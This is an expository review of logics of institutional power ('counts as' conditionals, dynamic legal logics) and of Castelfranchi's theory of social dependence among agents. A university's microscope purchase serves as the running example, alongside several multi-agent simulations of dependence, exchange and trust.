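According to Grossi and Jones, Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre treat the normative system itself as an agent whose beliefs are its constitutive rules and whose desires are its regulative rules. Both types of rule are written as pairs in input/output logic, where (p, m) means that input p yields output m.

Let f be "a and b support each other", and suppose the law contains the constitutive pair (p, m) and the regulative pair (m, f). Given p as input, the constitutive rules output m. The regulative rules then take m as input and output f as an obligation. The two stages match Ross's picture, in which "married" connects the facts to their legal consequences. Because the input facts do not automatically pass into the output, rain does not become official either.

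The simple two-stage version has drawbacks. Its regulative rules receive only institutional facts, so a duty that depends on the date needs a further constitutive rule to make the date an institutional fact. Boella and van der Torre also study more complex connections between the stages. The usual version also lets one strengthen the input, deriving (p ∧ d, m) from (p, m), so the threatened registrar's pronouncement still makes a marriage. The comparison with an agent works less well for beliefs than for desires. A person who believes that a and b are married may be wrong, but if the law "believes" it, they are married in law.

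### Which principles the logics share

Grossi and Jones compare five of these conditionals. Their table omits defeasible logic and input/output logic, in which "counts as" is a relation between premises and conclusions instead of a connective.

| Principle | Classificatory | Proper classificatory | Jones and Sergot | Gelati and colleagues | Lorini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituting equivalents | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
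| Joining antecedents, joining consequents | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Transitivity | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Cumulative transitivity: from A ⇒ B and (A ∧ B) ⇒ C to A ⇒ C | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Reflexivity: A ⇒ A | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Weakening the consequent | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Strengthening the antecedent | yes | no | no | no | no |

Below the top two rows the logics disagree, and the disputed principles are connected, as the threatened registrar shows:

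1. (p ∧ d) ⇒s (p ∧ d), by reflexivity.
2. (p ∧ d) ⇒s p, by weakening the consequent.
3. p ⇒s m. (The rule.)
4. (p ∧ d) ⇒s m, by transitivity.

Anyone who accepts reflexivity, weakening and transitivity must therefore accept that the ceremony under threat makes a marriage. Jones and Sergot keep only transitivity, while Gelati and colleagues give up transitivity and keep the other two. Classification keeps all three, so it leads to the unwanted conclusion.

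Keeping transitivity causes a problem when the second of two linked rules has exceptions. Suppose that a ceremony abroad counts as a marriage, and that a marriage counts as a ground for a tax allowance, except when the ceremony took place abroad. Jones and Sergot have to say that the second rule is false as stated and write the exception into it. Transitivity fails for proper classification for a less interesting reason. If A counts as B and B counts as A, transitivity would make A count as A, which proper classification excludes because it is true everywhere.

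Jones and Sergot's logic lacks cumulative transitivity, but this makes little difference. Let c be "the couple are entitled to a certificate", and suppose that p ⇒s m and (p ∧ m) ⇒s c. Their logic does not let us derive p ⇒s c. But once the registrar has pronounced the couple married, Dsp and Dsm follow, and the constraint Ds((p ∧ m) → c) then gives Dsc, which means that the couple are officially entitled to the certificate.

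The two entries for Gelati and colleagues seem to describe the arrow ⇝ and not the counts-as conditional built from it. By their definition of the conditional, A ⇒s A would require that A is normally official whenever it holds, which would again make rain official. Weakening would allow the step from an official bid to an official bid or drink of water, which Governatori and Rotolo reject.

Logicians also disagree about contraposition, which is not in the table. On the classificatory reading, if the pronouncement counts as a marriage, then the couple's not being married counts as the registrar's not having made the pronouncement. This is fine as an implication, but the couple's being unmarried does not bring it about that the registrar made no pronouncement. This is perhaps the clearest sign that classification leaves out the direction in which official facts come about.

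### Adding a logic of action

Grossi and Jones list the connection between "counts as" and logics of action first among the open problems. Jones and Sergot used the action operator Ex inside their conditional from the beginning, but few later writers on "counts as" had dealt with action systematically. Grossi and Jones mention one recent attempt, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions* (2011).

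Herzig and colleagues divide basic facts into physical and institutional ones. An action makes a basic fact true or false. Agents can directly change only physical facts, but two relations extend the effects of their actions. One physical action may cause another, as pulling a trigger causes a shooting. An action may also count as an institutional action, but only when the agent performs it in a certain role. For example, when a registrar makes p true (a couple is pronounced married), this counts as making m true (the couple is married). The couple is single before the pronouncement and married after it, as *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* would require.

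The logic has axioms that translate each statement about the result of an action into one about the present. If agent i can achieve m by making p true, then i is able to make p true, and either i has a role in which making p true counts as making m true, or m is already true and none of i's roles makes the action undo it. Because of these translations, checking whether a formula can be true is no harder in the worst case than in ordinary propositional logic.

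The bride's mother, who persuades the registrar, is still a problem. If we treat her persuasion as an action that causes the pronouncement, p becomes true but the couple stay unmarried, because only the roles of the agent who acts have institutional effects, and she is not a registrar. We can avoid this by treating the persuasion and the registrar's act as two successive actions. The couple are then married and she correctly has no power to marry people, but the logic can't express that she got him to do it, because it has no equivalent of EyExR.

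The definition of institutional power is also too broad. It gives an agent the power to achieve a result if the result already holds or if one of the agent's available actions would achieve it, so a passer-by has the power to marry any couple who are already married. Jones and Sergot's formula does not have this consequence. Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that their model has a single institution and that nobody can change its counts-as rules. Grossi and Jones mention an earlier dynamic version of the classificatory logic that lets people add such rules to a context or remove them.

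Other recent work treats power mainly as the capacity to change duties and permissions. *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences* (Dong and Roy, 2021) adapts dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how announcements change what people know, to describe how legal acts change norms. It covers both power and immunity, Hohfeld's term for the position of somebody whose legal relations another person cannot change. As in Herzig and colleagues' logic, one can translate statements about what holds after such an act into statements about the present, here about static normative positions. The logic has a complete set of axioms. Dong and Roy use a case from German contract law to show that it distinguishes what a person is legally able to do from what they are legally permitted to do, which the theory of normative positions could not do.

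Van Eijck and Ju worked on the same problem for private law, where the basic relations are claims and duties. A model in their *Modeling dynamics of legal relations with dynamic logic* (2024) specifies the basic facts, which of them each agent can change, the agents' claims and duties about such changes, and their powers to alter those claims and duties. It therefore represents practical ability, duty and power separately, much as the 2026 model of the broker with the Lego collection does. In an earlier draft, *Modelling Legal Relations With Dynamic Logic* (2016), they call their model a gross oversimplification because it leaves out the flow of time. Powers often depend on time in practice. For example, a head of department's power to sign may start on the first of August and lapse when the money runs out.

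## Castelfranchi's account of power and dependence

After the head signs, the supplier still has to ship a microscope and someone in the finance office has to send the money. Jones and Sergot's formulas cover the debt but not these people's cooperation. Castelfranchi begins with what one agent can do for itself, derives from this what agents need from one another, and comes to official power last.

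### What an agent can do for itself

Castelfranchi uses "power-of" for an agent's capacity to reach a goal of its own. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) defines a task τ = (α, g) as an action α paired with the goal g that it serves. Pow(x, τ, c, t) is true if agent x has the skills and resources to bring about g by doing α in context c at time t. LoPow, the lack of power, is the negation of Pow. Context and time matter, since a head who can place an order on Monday cannot do so later if the purchasing system is down, but the paper mostly omits them for simplicity.

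Each agent has a degree of ability for each task, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability of success. If the agent has the power to do the task, the number is above a high threshold σ, and if it lacks the power, the number is below a lower threshold ζ. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that we are uncertain when the number falls between the two, but their formulas leave no room for this case. Suppose σ is 0.9, ζ is 0.3, and the administrator gets the order form right six times in ten. Since 0.6 is not above 0.9, the administrator does not have the power. Lacking the power (LoPow) is the negation of having it (Pow), so the number must be below 0.3, which it isn't. The easiest repair is to let "has the power" and "lacks the power" both be false of the same agent.

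Falcone and Castelfranchi also conclude that an agent unaware of a power does not really have it, because nobody pursues a goal without some belief that success is possible. If nobody has told the new head that the department's spending card is in a drawer, the head cannot buy a lens with it. The head gains this power when the administrator mentions the card, although the card and the head's skills have not changed.

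Because power-of is always relative to a goal, the theory needs reasonably definite goals, and people's goals often aren't definite. Falcone and Castelfranchi require only that the goal be potentially active, so a university that could buy a field but doesn't want one can still have the power to buy it. Castelfranchi also uses "goal" very broadly. In *For a science of layered mechanisms* (2014), the term covers wishes, desires and concerns, and a goal becomes an intention in stages, as the agent judges it possible, prefers it to competing goals and plans how to reach it.

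It is harder to decide how to describe the goal. If the head wants this particular model of microscope, only one firm can help. If the head wants clear pictures of cells, the hospital across the road could also help, because its microscope is unused in the afternoons. The head may not know which of these is the real goal until they see the price. The theory determines whom the head depends on under each description, but gives no way to choose between the descriptions.

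### When another agent has what is missing

An agent that lacks a power may find that somebody else has it. Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992), in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, defined dependence for such cases, and Miceli and Cesta (1993), in *Strategic Social Planning*, restate the definition. Agent x depends on agent y for an action α that serves a goal p when four conditions hold:

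- GOAL(x, p): x has the goal p.
- ¬CANDO(x, α): x cannot do α.
- CANDO(y, α): y can do α.
- DONE-BY(y, α) ⊃ EVENTUALLY p: if y does α, p will come about.

The 2022 version is shorter: ObjDep(x, y, τ) = LoPow(x, τ) ∧ Pow(y, τ). "Obj" stands for "objective", because the relation is meant to hold whatever the two agents believe or want. In the purchase, each party depends on at least one other:

| Who depends | On whom | Goal | What is missing |
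|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Supplier | The department has a microscope | Making and delivering one |
| Head | Administrator | The order is in the purchasing system | Knowing how to use the system |
| Administrator | Head | The order goes out before the financial year ends | The head's signature |
| Supplier | University | The supplier gets its money | The money |

In the older definition, if ⊃ is the ordinary "if … then" of propositional logic, the last condition is true whenever y does not do α. The porter can juggle and the head cannot, so the head would then depend on the porter's juggling for the microscope as long as the porter never juggles. The condition has to mean that α would bring about p if y did it. In the newer definition, Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that Pow(y, τ) implies that the goal is at least potentially active for y. Read strictly, this means that nobody could depend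 on a supplier who had no interest in whether the department has a microscope. The 1992 version avoids this problem because it requires only x to have the goal.

Falcone and Castelfranchi's verbal explanation is also looser than their formula, because it lets x depend on y even when x's own means are only less convenient. A head who could ring three suppliers in an afternoon depends on the administrator for quotations under the explanation, but not under the formula. The explanation fits ordinary offices better, because people hand over many tasks they could do themselves. But it makes dependence a matter of degree, which neither definition can express.

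An agent may depend on several others at once. If three firms sell a suitable microscope, the head needs only one of them, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call OR-dependence. If the order needs both the administrator and the finance office, this is AND-dependence. The head can buy from another firm if one refuses, but either the administrator or the finance office can stop the purchase.

### From need to influence

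If the head depends on the supplier, the supplier has power-over the head. It can deliver or refuse, and so it can reward the head or frustrate the head's plans, whether or not the head has noticed. To influence the head it needs something more, because the head has to believe in the dependence. In the 1992 theory, as Miceli and Cesta present it, this belief produces two new goals:

1. If x believes that it depends on y for α, then x has the goal that y does α.
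2. Nobody performs an action without wanting to, so x also has the goal that y wants to do α.

The head at first wanted a microscope, and now also wants to influence the supplier's mind. According to Castelfranchi and colleagues, the dependence that gives the head this second goal also gives the supplier the power to influence the head, and perhaps get the head to pay in advance.

The first step is too simple. By the definition, a department head who could buy a microscope from any of three firms depends on each of them. If the head believes this, the rule gives the head the goal that each firm delivers, and the department will get three microscopes. The rule should produce the goal that one of the firms delivers.

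Miceli and Cesta wanted their program, CogAgent, to search for an agent that was willing to help as well as able. In their example, John cannot restart the email server at his research centre, but Carol can. He has three options. If Carol needs email too, he can wait for her to restart the server for her own sake. He can also hope for goal adoption, in which Carol takes on his goal because it is his. She might do so out of kindness, because her role requires it, or because she owes him a favour. Or he can look for something that she needs from him. If she needs a translation into ancient Greek, which he can do and she cannot, he can create a link between the two tasks by promising to translate if she restarts the server or threatening not to if she doesn't.

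John's choice affects what he wants Carol to know. If he plans to exploit her, he hides his need, because she might expect something in return or think less of him. He may also tell her that restarting the server would be good for her. If he hopes for her benevolence, he shows his need and may exaggerate it. If he wants an exchange, he admits that he needs her and points out that she needs him, which restores the balance of power between them.

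Miceli and Cesta also mention threats to do something that would thwart one of Carol's other goals. Dependence explains threats less well, since a robber has power over a passer-by who needs nothing from him. We could fit this into the definition by treating "leaving the passer-by alone" as an action only the robber can perform, but then everybody depends on everyone who is able to hurt them. It seems better to accept two sources of power-over, the ability to help and the ability to harm. Falcone and Castelfranchi start by observing that one agent's actions may favour or hamper another's goals, so their theory has room for both.

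### The same goal or different goals

John's dependence on Carol is unilateral until he finds something she needs from him. When two agents depend on each other, Castelfranchi distinguishes cases where they want the same thing from cases where they want different things.

In reciprocal dependence, two agents depend on each other for different goals. The head wants a microscope and the supplier wants money, and neither cares whether the other is satisfied. This is the basis of exchange. Each side would be happy to get what it wants without giving anything in return, which is why suppliers ask for signed orders.

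In mutual dependence, both agents have the same goal, and each can do something for it that the other cannot. For example, the head and the administrator may both want the purchase to go through before the money lapses, but only the administrator can enter the order and only the head can sign it. Mutual dependence is the basis of cooperation. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that cheating here is self-defeating, because an agent that doesn't do its part won't achieve its own goal. That is true if both parts are necessary. Two neighbours who each want a fence that either could build alone are not mutually dependent by this definition, and each may well wait for the other to build it.

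These two forms of dependence explain why agents with their own interests interact. In their 1993 paper, Castelfranchi and colleagues hold that a theory of interaction has to explain why agents have social goals. Miceli and Cesta likewise complain that researchers in artificial intelligence mostly took benevolence or common goals for granted. In the dependence theory, an agent turns to others when it has a problem it can't solve alone.

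### Dependence that nobody has noticed

Castelfranchi argues that agents depend on one another before anyone is aware of it. In *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems* (1992), Castelfranchi and Conte oppose a view they call hypercognitive, on which social relations exist only as far as agents represent them in their minds, and agents share nearly all their knowledge of one another. They object that this view cannot explain how such representations arise. If John's need for Carol were just his belief that he needed her, he could not discover the need or be wrong about it.

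Castelfranchi and Conte also describe accidental cooperation, which nobody intends. They define it as mutual dependence together with the performance of both acts. In their example, a variation on one from Richard Power's article *Mutual intention* (1984), two vandals independently arrive at a gallery to destroy the same picture. A guard stops one of them, and while that vandal distracts the guard, the other tears the picture. The vandals share a goal and each does what the other needs, but neither knows it. For full cooperation, they would also have to know that they depended on each other, know that they both knew this, and have the further common goal that both of them act.

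In cases between these two kinds, there is a plan, but the people who carry it out do not know it. Somebody who owns other pictures by the same artist might send both vandals to raise the value of her collection, without telling either about the other. Many organisations work somewhat like this. An administrator who enters orders all day may not know which research they serve, and cooperates because somebody designed the job that way.

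In the last kind, nobody has the plan. Producers want to sell and consumers avoid bad products, so the quality of goods rises, though neither group aimed at this. Castelfranchi and Conte call this improvement a function of the two groups' behaviour, meaning an unintended effect that helps the behaviour to continue. They treat such a function as a goal outside any mind. This extends the theory to insects and markets. But power-of was an agent's capacity to reach its own goals, and a goal outside every mind belongs to no agent, so it is unclear who could have or lack the power to reach it.

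### False beliefs about dependence

Objective dependence helps determine whether a plan succeeds, but agents act on what they believe. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore define subjective dependence as a belief in objective dependence: SubjDep(x, y, τ) = Bel_x(ObjDep(x, y, τ)). An agent can depend on another without believing it does, or believe it does when it does not. Both cases can arise with the microscope once it is in the laboratory and needs calibrating every year.

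Suppose the supplier tells the department head that only its own engineers can calibrate the equipment, and the head signs an expensive service contract, although the department's technician could do the job. The head doesn't depend on the supplier, but the mistaken belief that he or she does gives the supplier enough influence to get the contract signed. If the technician speaks up, the supplier loses this influence, even though its engineers are as skilled as before.

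Now suppose that calibration does require a file that only the supplier has, but the head is sure that the technician can manage without it. The supplier has power-over the head but cannot use it, and the head rejects its offer of a contract. Miceli and Cesta make the same point about Carol and John, who has nothing to bargain with until Carol knows that he can read ancient Greek.

An agent can wrongly believe that it depends on another because it underrates itself, overrates the other, or both. A mistaken belief in independence comes from the opposite errors. Agents can also be wrong about each other's beliefs. If the supplier wrongly thinks that the head believes a rival firm could do the calibration, it may offer an unnecessary discount. Falcone and Castelfranchi's full description of a group of agents therefore has three layers: who depends on whom, who believes that they depend on whom,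 and what agents think others believe about this. They hold that real negotiation requires both parties to be aware of what each could do for the other.

An agent can also work on these layers deliberately. Falcone and Castelfranchi list several ways in which one agent can increase another's dependence on it:

- Take away a skill or resource from the other agent, or make it believe that it has lost one.
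- Give it a new goal that it cannot reach alone.
- Make competitors look less able or less willing.
- Improve its own abilities, or its reputation for having them, for example by acquiring a certificate that is costly to get.

Most salespeople would recognise these methods. The second also helps explain why goals are hard to describe, because the head who wanted clear pictures of cells may leave a demonstration wanting that particular microscope.

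The requirement that agents know their own powers makes it hard to explain how an agent could falsely believe that it depends on another. Suppose the head could use the purchasing system but believes that only the administrator can. Falcone and Castelfranchi class this as a false belief in dependence. But if an agent unaware of a power does not have it, the head lacks the power, the administrator has it, and the dependence is objective, so holding the belief makes it true. Falcone and Castelfranchi partly see this, since they write that such an agent has the power "objectively and potentially". The solution is to distinguish having the means from being able to use them. The head has the means, so in that sense the belief is false, but the head will need the administrator until somebody corrects the belief. Castelfranchi's claim that dependence exists before anyone notices it is then a claim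 about means.

### What Emerson had already said

Sociologists had connected power with dependence long before the Rome group did. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), Richard Emerson held that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence increases with how much B cares about goals that A controls, and decreases with how easily B can reach them elsewhere. Exchange theorists built on this idea. Pratto (2020) summarises their view as one party having power over another that needs things from it and cannot get them elsewhere. Pratto also describes the broader view that power belongs to a relationship rather than an agent as the predominant one.

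Power-over in Castelfranchi's theory is very close to Emerson's, so equating power with dependence is not new. His definition is poorer in one respect, because his formulas make dependence either present or absent, whereas Emerson's has degrees. In Castelfranchi's formulas, a head with one possible supplier and a head with ten depend equally on a given supplier. Miceli and Cesta refer to the 1992 paper's treatment of degrees and say the subject deserves more careful examination. In 2022 Falcone and Castelfranchi still list the degree of dependence as future work, to be based on factors such as the value of the goal and the number of alternative agents. These are nearly the two variables that Emerson used sixty years earlier, though their paper does not cite him.

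Castelfranchi largely keeps Emerson's equation and adds to it. He derives power-over from power-of, so he can state which action, plan or resource x lacks, and a program can then look for somebody who has it. He separates dependence for a shared goal from dependence for different goals, because only the second gives both sides a reason to cheat. He also represents beliefs about dependence separately, so the theory can describe a supplier who gains influence by misleading a customer. Emerson's equation alone does not distinguish this supplier from one the customer really needs.

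Emerson and Castelfranchi also seem to disagree about where unequal power leads. Emerson thought that unbalanced relations are unstable, because the weaker party can want less, find other sources, form a coalition or offer the stronger party status. Castelfranchi (2015), in *Some Issues on Power Cognitive Foundation, Complex Dynamics, Social Functions*, argues that the spontaneous trend is necessarily towards inequality, because agents accumulate power and their social power increases their personal power. For example, a supplier with many dependent customers earns the money to improve its products. Both tendencies surely exist. Emerson's weaker party needs other sources, and the supplier's success may drive out the other firms, so Castelfranchi's trend may prevail where alternatives are few. But "necessarily" is too strong, since customers sometimes organise.

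### How other people's recognition creates official power

The head's signature also fits the theory of power-of, though the head could not make it effective alone. Castelfranchi discussed official power in *The Micro-Macro Constitution of Power* (2003), which connects the powers of single agents with those of the collective they belong to. In *The cognitive and behavioral mediation of institutions* (2006), Tummolini and Castelfranchi analyse how an official act achieves its effect. They accept that constitutive rules describe what an institution is conceptually, and add an account of the processes of recognition through which agents gain what they call artificial powers.

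Consider the same person before and after becoming head of department. Beforehand, writing a name at the bottom of an order form gets nobody a microscope. Afterwards it does, though the person's hand is no more skilful. The difference is in other people:

1. The supplier, the administrator and the finance office take the signature to be the university's order.
2. They act accordingly, so the supplier ships and the finance office pays.
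3. The head can therefore obtain a microscope by signing, and has a new power-of.

Tummolini and Castelfranchi conclude that an official act is a collective act, although the participants see it as the act of one person. The head says "I bought a microscope", but many people bought it. Castelfranchi describes money in the same way in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, where pieces of paper become money because people accept and use them as such. The finance office's compliance differs from John's arrangement with Carol, because the head does not have to make a new bargain with the office for every order.

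Tummolini and Castelfranchi call this way of giving someone a power a sort of collective permission. The phrase fits awkwardly with Jones and Sergot's distinction between power and permission. The head who signs in July against the dean's instruction has no permission to sign, but the finance office still pays. The collective must therefore be permitting the signature to take effect, even though the dean, one of its members, forbids the head to sign.

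The account also has to allow for people who recognise an obligation but do not meet it. A finance office does not abolish the head's power by paying late. In *Institutional Power, Collective Acceptance and Recognition*, the philosopher Titus Stahl proposes that people accept another's official status if they meet the obligations that come with it or accept being accountable when they fail. By this test, an office that pays late still recognises the head's signature if it apologises, but not if it sees nothing to apologise for.

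Jones and Sergot's analysis, like that of Herzig and colleagues, tells us what an official power is. Castelfranchi explains what keeps the power in being. The two accounts usually agree about an ordinary purchase, but they can differ when the rules and people's behaviour diverge:

| Case | Jones and Sergot | Tummolini and Castelfranchi |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone forgets a valid order | The university owes the money | The power survives if people would accept the order when reminded |
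| A clerk wrongly rejects a valid order | The university owes the money | The power survives if others correct the clerk |
| A former head signs, and everyone complies by mistake | No power, unless a further rule protects the supplier | Power in practice until somebody notices |
| Everyone, courts included, stops honouring heads' signatures, but the text of the regulations stays the same | The rule still gives the head the power | The power has gone |

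Jones and Sergot's answers are clearer for the first three cases, because the rule settles what people ought to recognise, and without it we could not call the clerk wrong. Castelfranchi's answer is better for the last case. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 168*, Searle also came to stress that institutions exist only as long as people recognise them. The counts-as conditional does not express this, since derivations from the rules of an institution that vanished two thousand years ago are still valid. The accounts fit together if what people recognise is the rule itself. Their recognition keeps the rule in force, and Jones and Sergot's logic then gives the consequences, including some nobody has thought of.

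Cicely Percival treated her wedding as valid, but the court did not. The court's official power to decide cannot fully explain why its recognition counts more than hers, because that power also depends on recognition. At some point the explanation must rest on people such as police officers and taxpayers who comply without any official power to do so, for whatever reasons they have. This is compatible with Castelfranchi's theory, in which agents have motives for obeying norms.

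Official power also creates new dependence. The administrator may know more about microscopes than the head and may have done all the work on the order, but still needs the head's signature. This gives the head power-over the administrator. When the head's term of office ends, the administrator needs the next head's signature instead.

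## Computing who depends on whom

In 1994 Jaime Sichman, Rosaria Conte, Castelfranchi and Yves Demazeau published a method that lets an agent calculate who depends on whom, using the 1992 definition of dependence and what it has recorded about the other agents. For example, when a head of department steps down, a program that handles the department's orders could use the method to find out whose signature the administrator now needs.

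### What each agent records

Each agent keeps an entry on every agent it knows, including itself. In the version that Sichman and Demazeau (2001) set out in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, an entry has four lists: the goals the agent wants to reach, the actions it can perform, the resources it controls and the plans it has. A plan consists of a goal and a sequence of actions, each with the resources it uses. To find out whom it depends on for a goal, agent x goes through its plans:

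1. If x has no plan for the goal, it cannot tell whom it needs.
2. If x can perform every action in at least one plan, it is "autonomous" for the goal and needs nobody.
3. Otherwise x is dependent. For each action that it cannot perform, it looks for agents that can, and it depends on each agent it finds.

"Autonomous" here means only self-sufficient. D'Inverno and Luck (1996), in *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks*, point out that a pocket calculator is autonomous by this definition because it has everything it needs to add two numbers.

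The third step also distinguishes AND-dependence from OR-dependence. AND-dependence arises when different agents must perform different actions in one plan, and OR-dependence arises when several agents can perform the same action or x has several plans. The full set of these links is x's dependence network.

Resources work the same way, but Sichman and Demazeau treat them separately because lending somebody a dictionary takes less effort than translating for them. They then leave resources out of the rest of the model.

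### A second supplier arrives

Consider the microscope purchase with three agents, and suppose that each of them knows all three plans.

| Agent | Goal | What it can do | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | The department has a microscope | sign | enter the order, sign, deliver |
| Administrator | The order is on file by the end of the year | enter the order | enter the order, sign |
| Supplier | The supplier makes a sale | deliver | sign, deliver |

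The head can sign but cannot enter the order or deliver a microscope, so the head depends on both the administrator and the supplier. The administrator and the supplier each lack only the signature, so both depend on the head but not on each other. The supplier is in a strong position because the head cannot get a microscope without it.

Suppose a second supplier arrives that can also deliver. By the calculation above, the head still depends on the first supplier, because that supplier can do something the head cannot, and it now depends on the second for the same reason. The head has gained a dependence relation, although the first supplier has lost power.

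D'Inverno and Luck propose a stricter definition, under which x depends on y only if every plan x has for the goal needs something that y can do and x cannot. This helps if the head has a second plan, such as borrowing the hospital's microscope, but not here, because the head's only plan still includes a delivery, which the first supplier can make.

A better test is to remove an agent from the network and check whether the goal is still within reach. Sichman and Demazeau supply what this requires. They call a plan feasible if, for each of its actions, some agent in the system can perform it, and a goal achievable if it has a feasible plan. They use these definitions to choose goals, but they also identify who can block one:

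| Goal | Who can block it, with one supplier | Who can block it, with two |
|---|---|---|
| Head's microscope | administrator, supplier | administrator |
| Administrator's filed order | head | head |
| First supplier's sale | head | head |
| Second supplier's sale | does not arise | head |

The administrator's power is unchanged. The head now has power over two suppliers, who can block the purchase only by acting together, so they have a reason to form a cartel.

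All this assumes that the head would buy from either firm. Falcone and Castelfranchi criticise accounts of social networks that consider only who has links to whom. They argue that a link is useful to an agent only if there is enough trust along it, and that people can manipulate trust because it consists of beliefs. If the head thinks the new supplier will send a broken microscope, the first supplier keeps its power, even though according to the table it has none.

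### Choosing a partner

Sichman and Demazeau assume that agents don't help one another for nothing, so x has to estimate who is likely to accept a proposal. It does this by repeating the calculation from the other side, to see whether y depends on x for anything. It also checks whether y would reach the same conclusion from the plans that x thinks y has. The order of preference is then:

- y and x need each other for the same goal, and both sets of plans imply this.
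- They need each other for the same goal by x's plans only, or for different goals by both sets of plans. These two cases are not ranked against each other.
- They need each other for different goals, by x's plans only.
- x needs y, but y needs nothing from x.

A shared goal is an advantage because y doesn't have to worry that x won't return the favour. If y already sees the dependence, x doesn't have to persuade y of it.

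In *DEPINT*, Sichman (1998) simulates a small research laboratory with a program of the same name. One researcher has three goals: a paper that combines multi-agent systems with social simulation (importance 30), a paper on multi-agent systems alone (20) and a review (10). At first the researcher is alone in the system and can complete only the review, so chooses it although it matters least. Then two colleagues arrive who know the typesetting language LaTeX, which both papers require. The paper on multi-agent systems alone becomes achievable, and the researcher asks each colleague in turn for help. Both refuse because they are offered nothing in exchange, and the researcher goes back to the review.

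A third colleague arrives who knows LaTeX and wants to write the same paper but has no plan for it. The researcher now asks this colleague first, because they share a goal, and the colleague accepts. So "achievable" in this program means only that somebody could help, and the researcher has to ask to find out whether anybody will.

In the final run, the three colleagues have left and a newcomer has joined. The researcher wrongly infers that the newcomer can write about social simulation, and proposes the most important paper. The newcomer refuses and corrects the mistake, and the researcher updates the entry. The correction works because the agents never lie and know themselves perfectly. Sichman and Demazeau admit that without the rule against lying, an agent could claim abilities it lacks to gain power.

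The 1994 version had no such mistakes because it assumed that any two agents have identical descriptions of each other. D'Inverno and Luck object that an autonomous agent can only infer another's plans from its behaviour. They also doubt that the method can recognise exchanges. If x has plans only for its own goals, it cannot see that y needs its help unless x and y share a goal. This problem does not arise in the laboratory, because its agents also have plans for goals that are not theirs. For example, the experts in telecommunications and signal processing must each review a paper in the other's field. Each has a plan for both reviews, so both can see that a swap would suit them.

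Cases where an agent needs several partners at once are harder. David, Sichman and Coelho (2001), in *Agent-Based Social Simulation with Coalitions in Social Reasoning*, describe an airline that wants to offer flights from Paris to Sydney. It can fly to Lisbon, but it needs a second airline from there to Hong Kong and a third from Hong Kong to Sydney. The second wants to sell flights from Lisbon to Moscow and needs the first for the leg from Paris, so these two can trade. The third needs nothing that the first can provide. In practice the first would pay the third, but money helps in this model only if somebody has entered it as an action or a resource.

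David and colleagues also describe what strengthens an agent's bargaining position. An agent x has more power over y if y needs x for several goals, and more ways of making an offer if y needs x for one goal but under several alternative plans.

### Exchanges among three

Because DEPINT forms only pairs, it misses exchanges that need three agents. Pistolesi and Modesti (2001), in *Complexity and State-transitions in Social Dependence Networks*, used a program called NET-PLEX to look for closed loops of any length. In their sample output, agent 1 needs e from agent 2, agent 2 needs b from agent 4, and agent 4 needs d from agent 1. No two of them can swap, so in DEPINT they would refuse each other's proposals, but all three could get what they want if each provided what another needs.

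They generated random groups of agents, with thirty runs for each group size, and found that agents were more satisfied where the loops were larger (a correlation of 0.71). This correlation is less informative than it sounds because they measured an agent's satisfaction by dividing the number of its links by the number of its goals, so agents with more links score higher almost by definition. They also found that the correlations changed abruptly at around eight to ten agents, and interpreted this as a possible route to chaos. With so few runs, chance seems at least as good an explanation.

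### Dependence against trust

In *Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies* (2023), Falcone and Sapienza tested whether it is better to ask an unreliable agent for help when no other agent can give it. They simulated six agents, three labelled human and three artificial, in a world of 32 blocks. The human agents could move only cylinders and cones, and the artificial agents only cubes and spheres. Each agent started with five blocks and had to build a stack of two blue blocks and put two light blocks on the table. It earned one point for each of these four blocks, one for the stack and one for finishing everything, for a maximum of 6.

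Agents post their requests on a shared blackboard, and two agents make a deal when each can do what the other needs. An agent's competence is its probability of succeeding at a task. Other agents estimate it as (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2), using the outcomes they have observed, and each deals only with agents whose estimated competence is above its own threshold. The results are averages over 1,000 runs.

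| Experiment | Threshold | Score | Share of tasks delegated | Success rate of delegated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unlimited deals, most trusted partner first | 0.25 | 1.39 | 32% | 53% |
| | 0.5 | 1.35 | 18% | 68% |
| | 0.75 | 1.27 | 6% | 76% |
| 2. One deal each, random partner above the threshold | 0.25 | 1.21 | 13% | 52% |
| | 0.5 | 1.22 | 9% | 65% |
| | 0.75 | 1.25 | 4% | 68% |
| 3. As in 2, with every competence either 0.4 or 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.55 | 22% | 63% |
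| | 0.75 | 1.57 | 7% | 78% |

In the first experiment the least selective agents did best, scoring about 9% more than the most selective. Their partners failed nearly half the time, but a failure only lost them time, and they could try again. When each agent could use dependence only once, the order reversed, though the differences were very small.

The formula for trust partly explains why selective agents delegated so little. An agent nobody has observed gets an estimate of 0.5, so a selective agent with a threshold of 0.75 will not deal with it until it has succeeded at least three times. The selective agent may spend much of a thirty-interaction run waiting.

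Falcone and Sapienza conclude that where resources are scarce and failure has minor consequences, it is better to rely on an untrustworthy partner than to give up. The first experiment supports this. They add that an agent gains more from having skills that others need than from a reputation for being trustworthy. The experiments do not test this second claim, because they compare agents that differ in how selective they are, not in how much others trust them. They also include no agents that ignore dependence altogether, so they cannot measure how much the networks help.

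### Dependence in games

In 1992, Castelfranchi and colleagues hoped for "a calculus to obtain predictions" about how dependent agents behave. Game theory already offers predictions, and *Dependence Theory via Game Theory* (Grossi and Turrini, 2010) uses it to define dependence. In *Dependency in Cooperative Boolean Games* (2009), Sauro, van der Torre and Villata had already drawn dependence networks for a special class of games.

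A game consists of players, their strategies, and their preferences over the outcomes. Player i depends on player j for an outcome if j's strategy in it is the best one for i, given what everyone else does. In a stronger version, j's strategy must be best for i whatever the others do.

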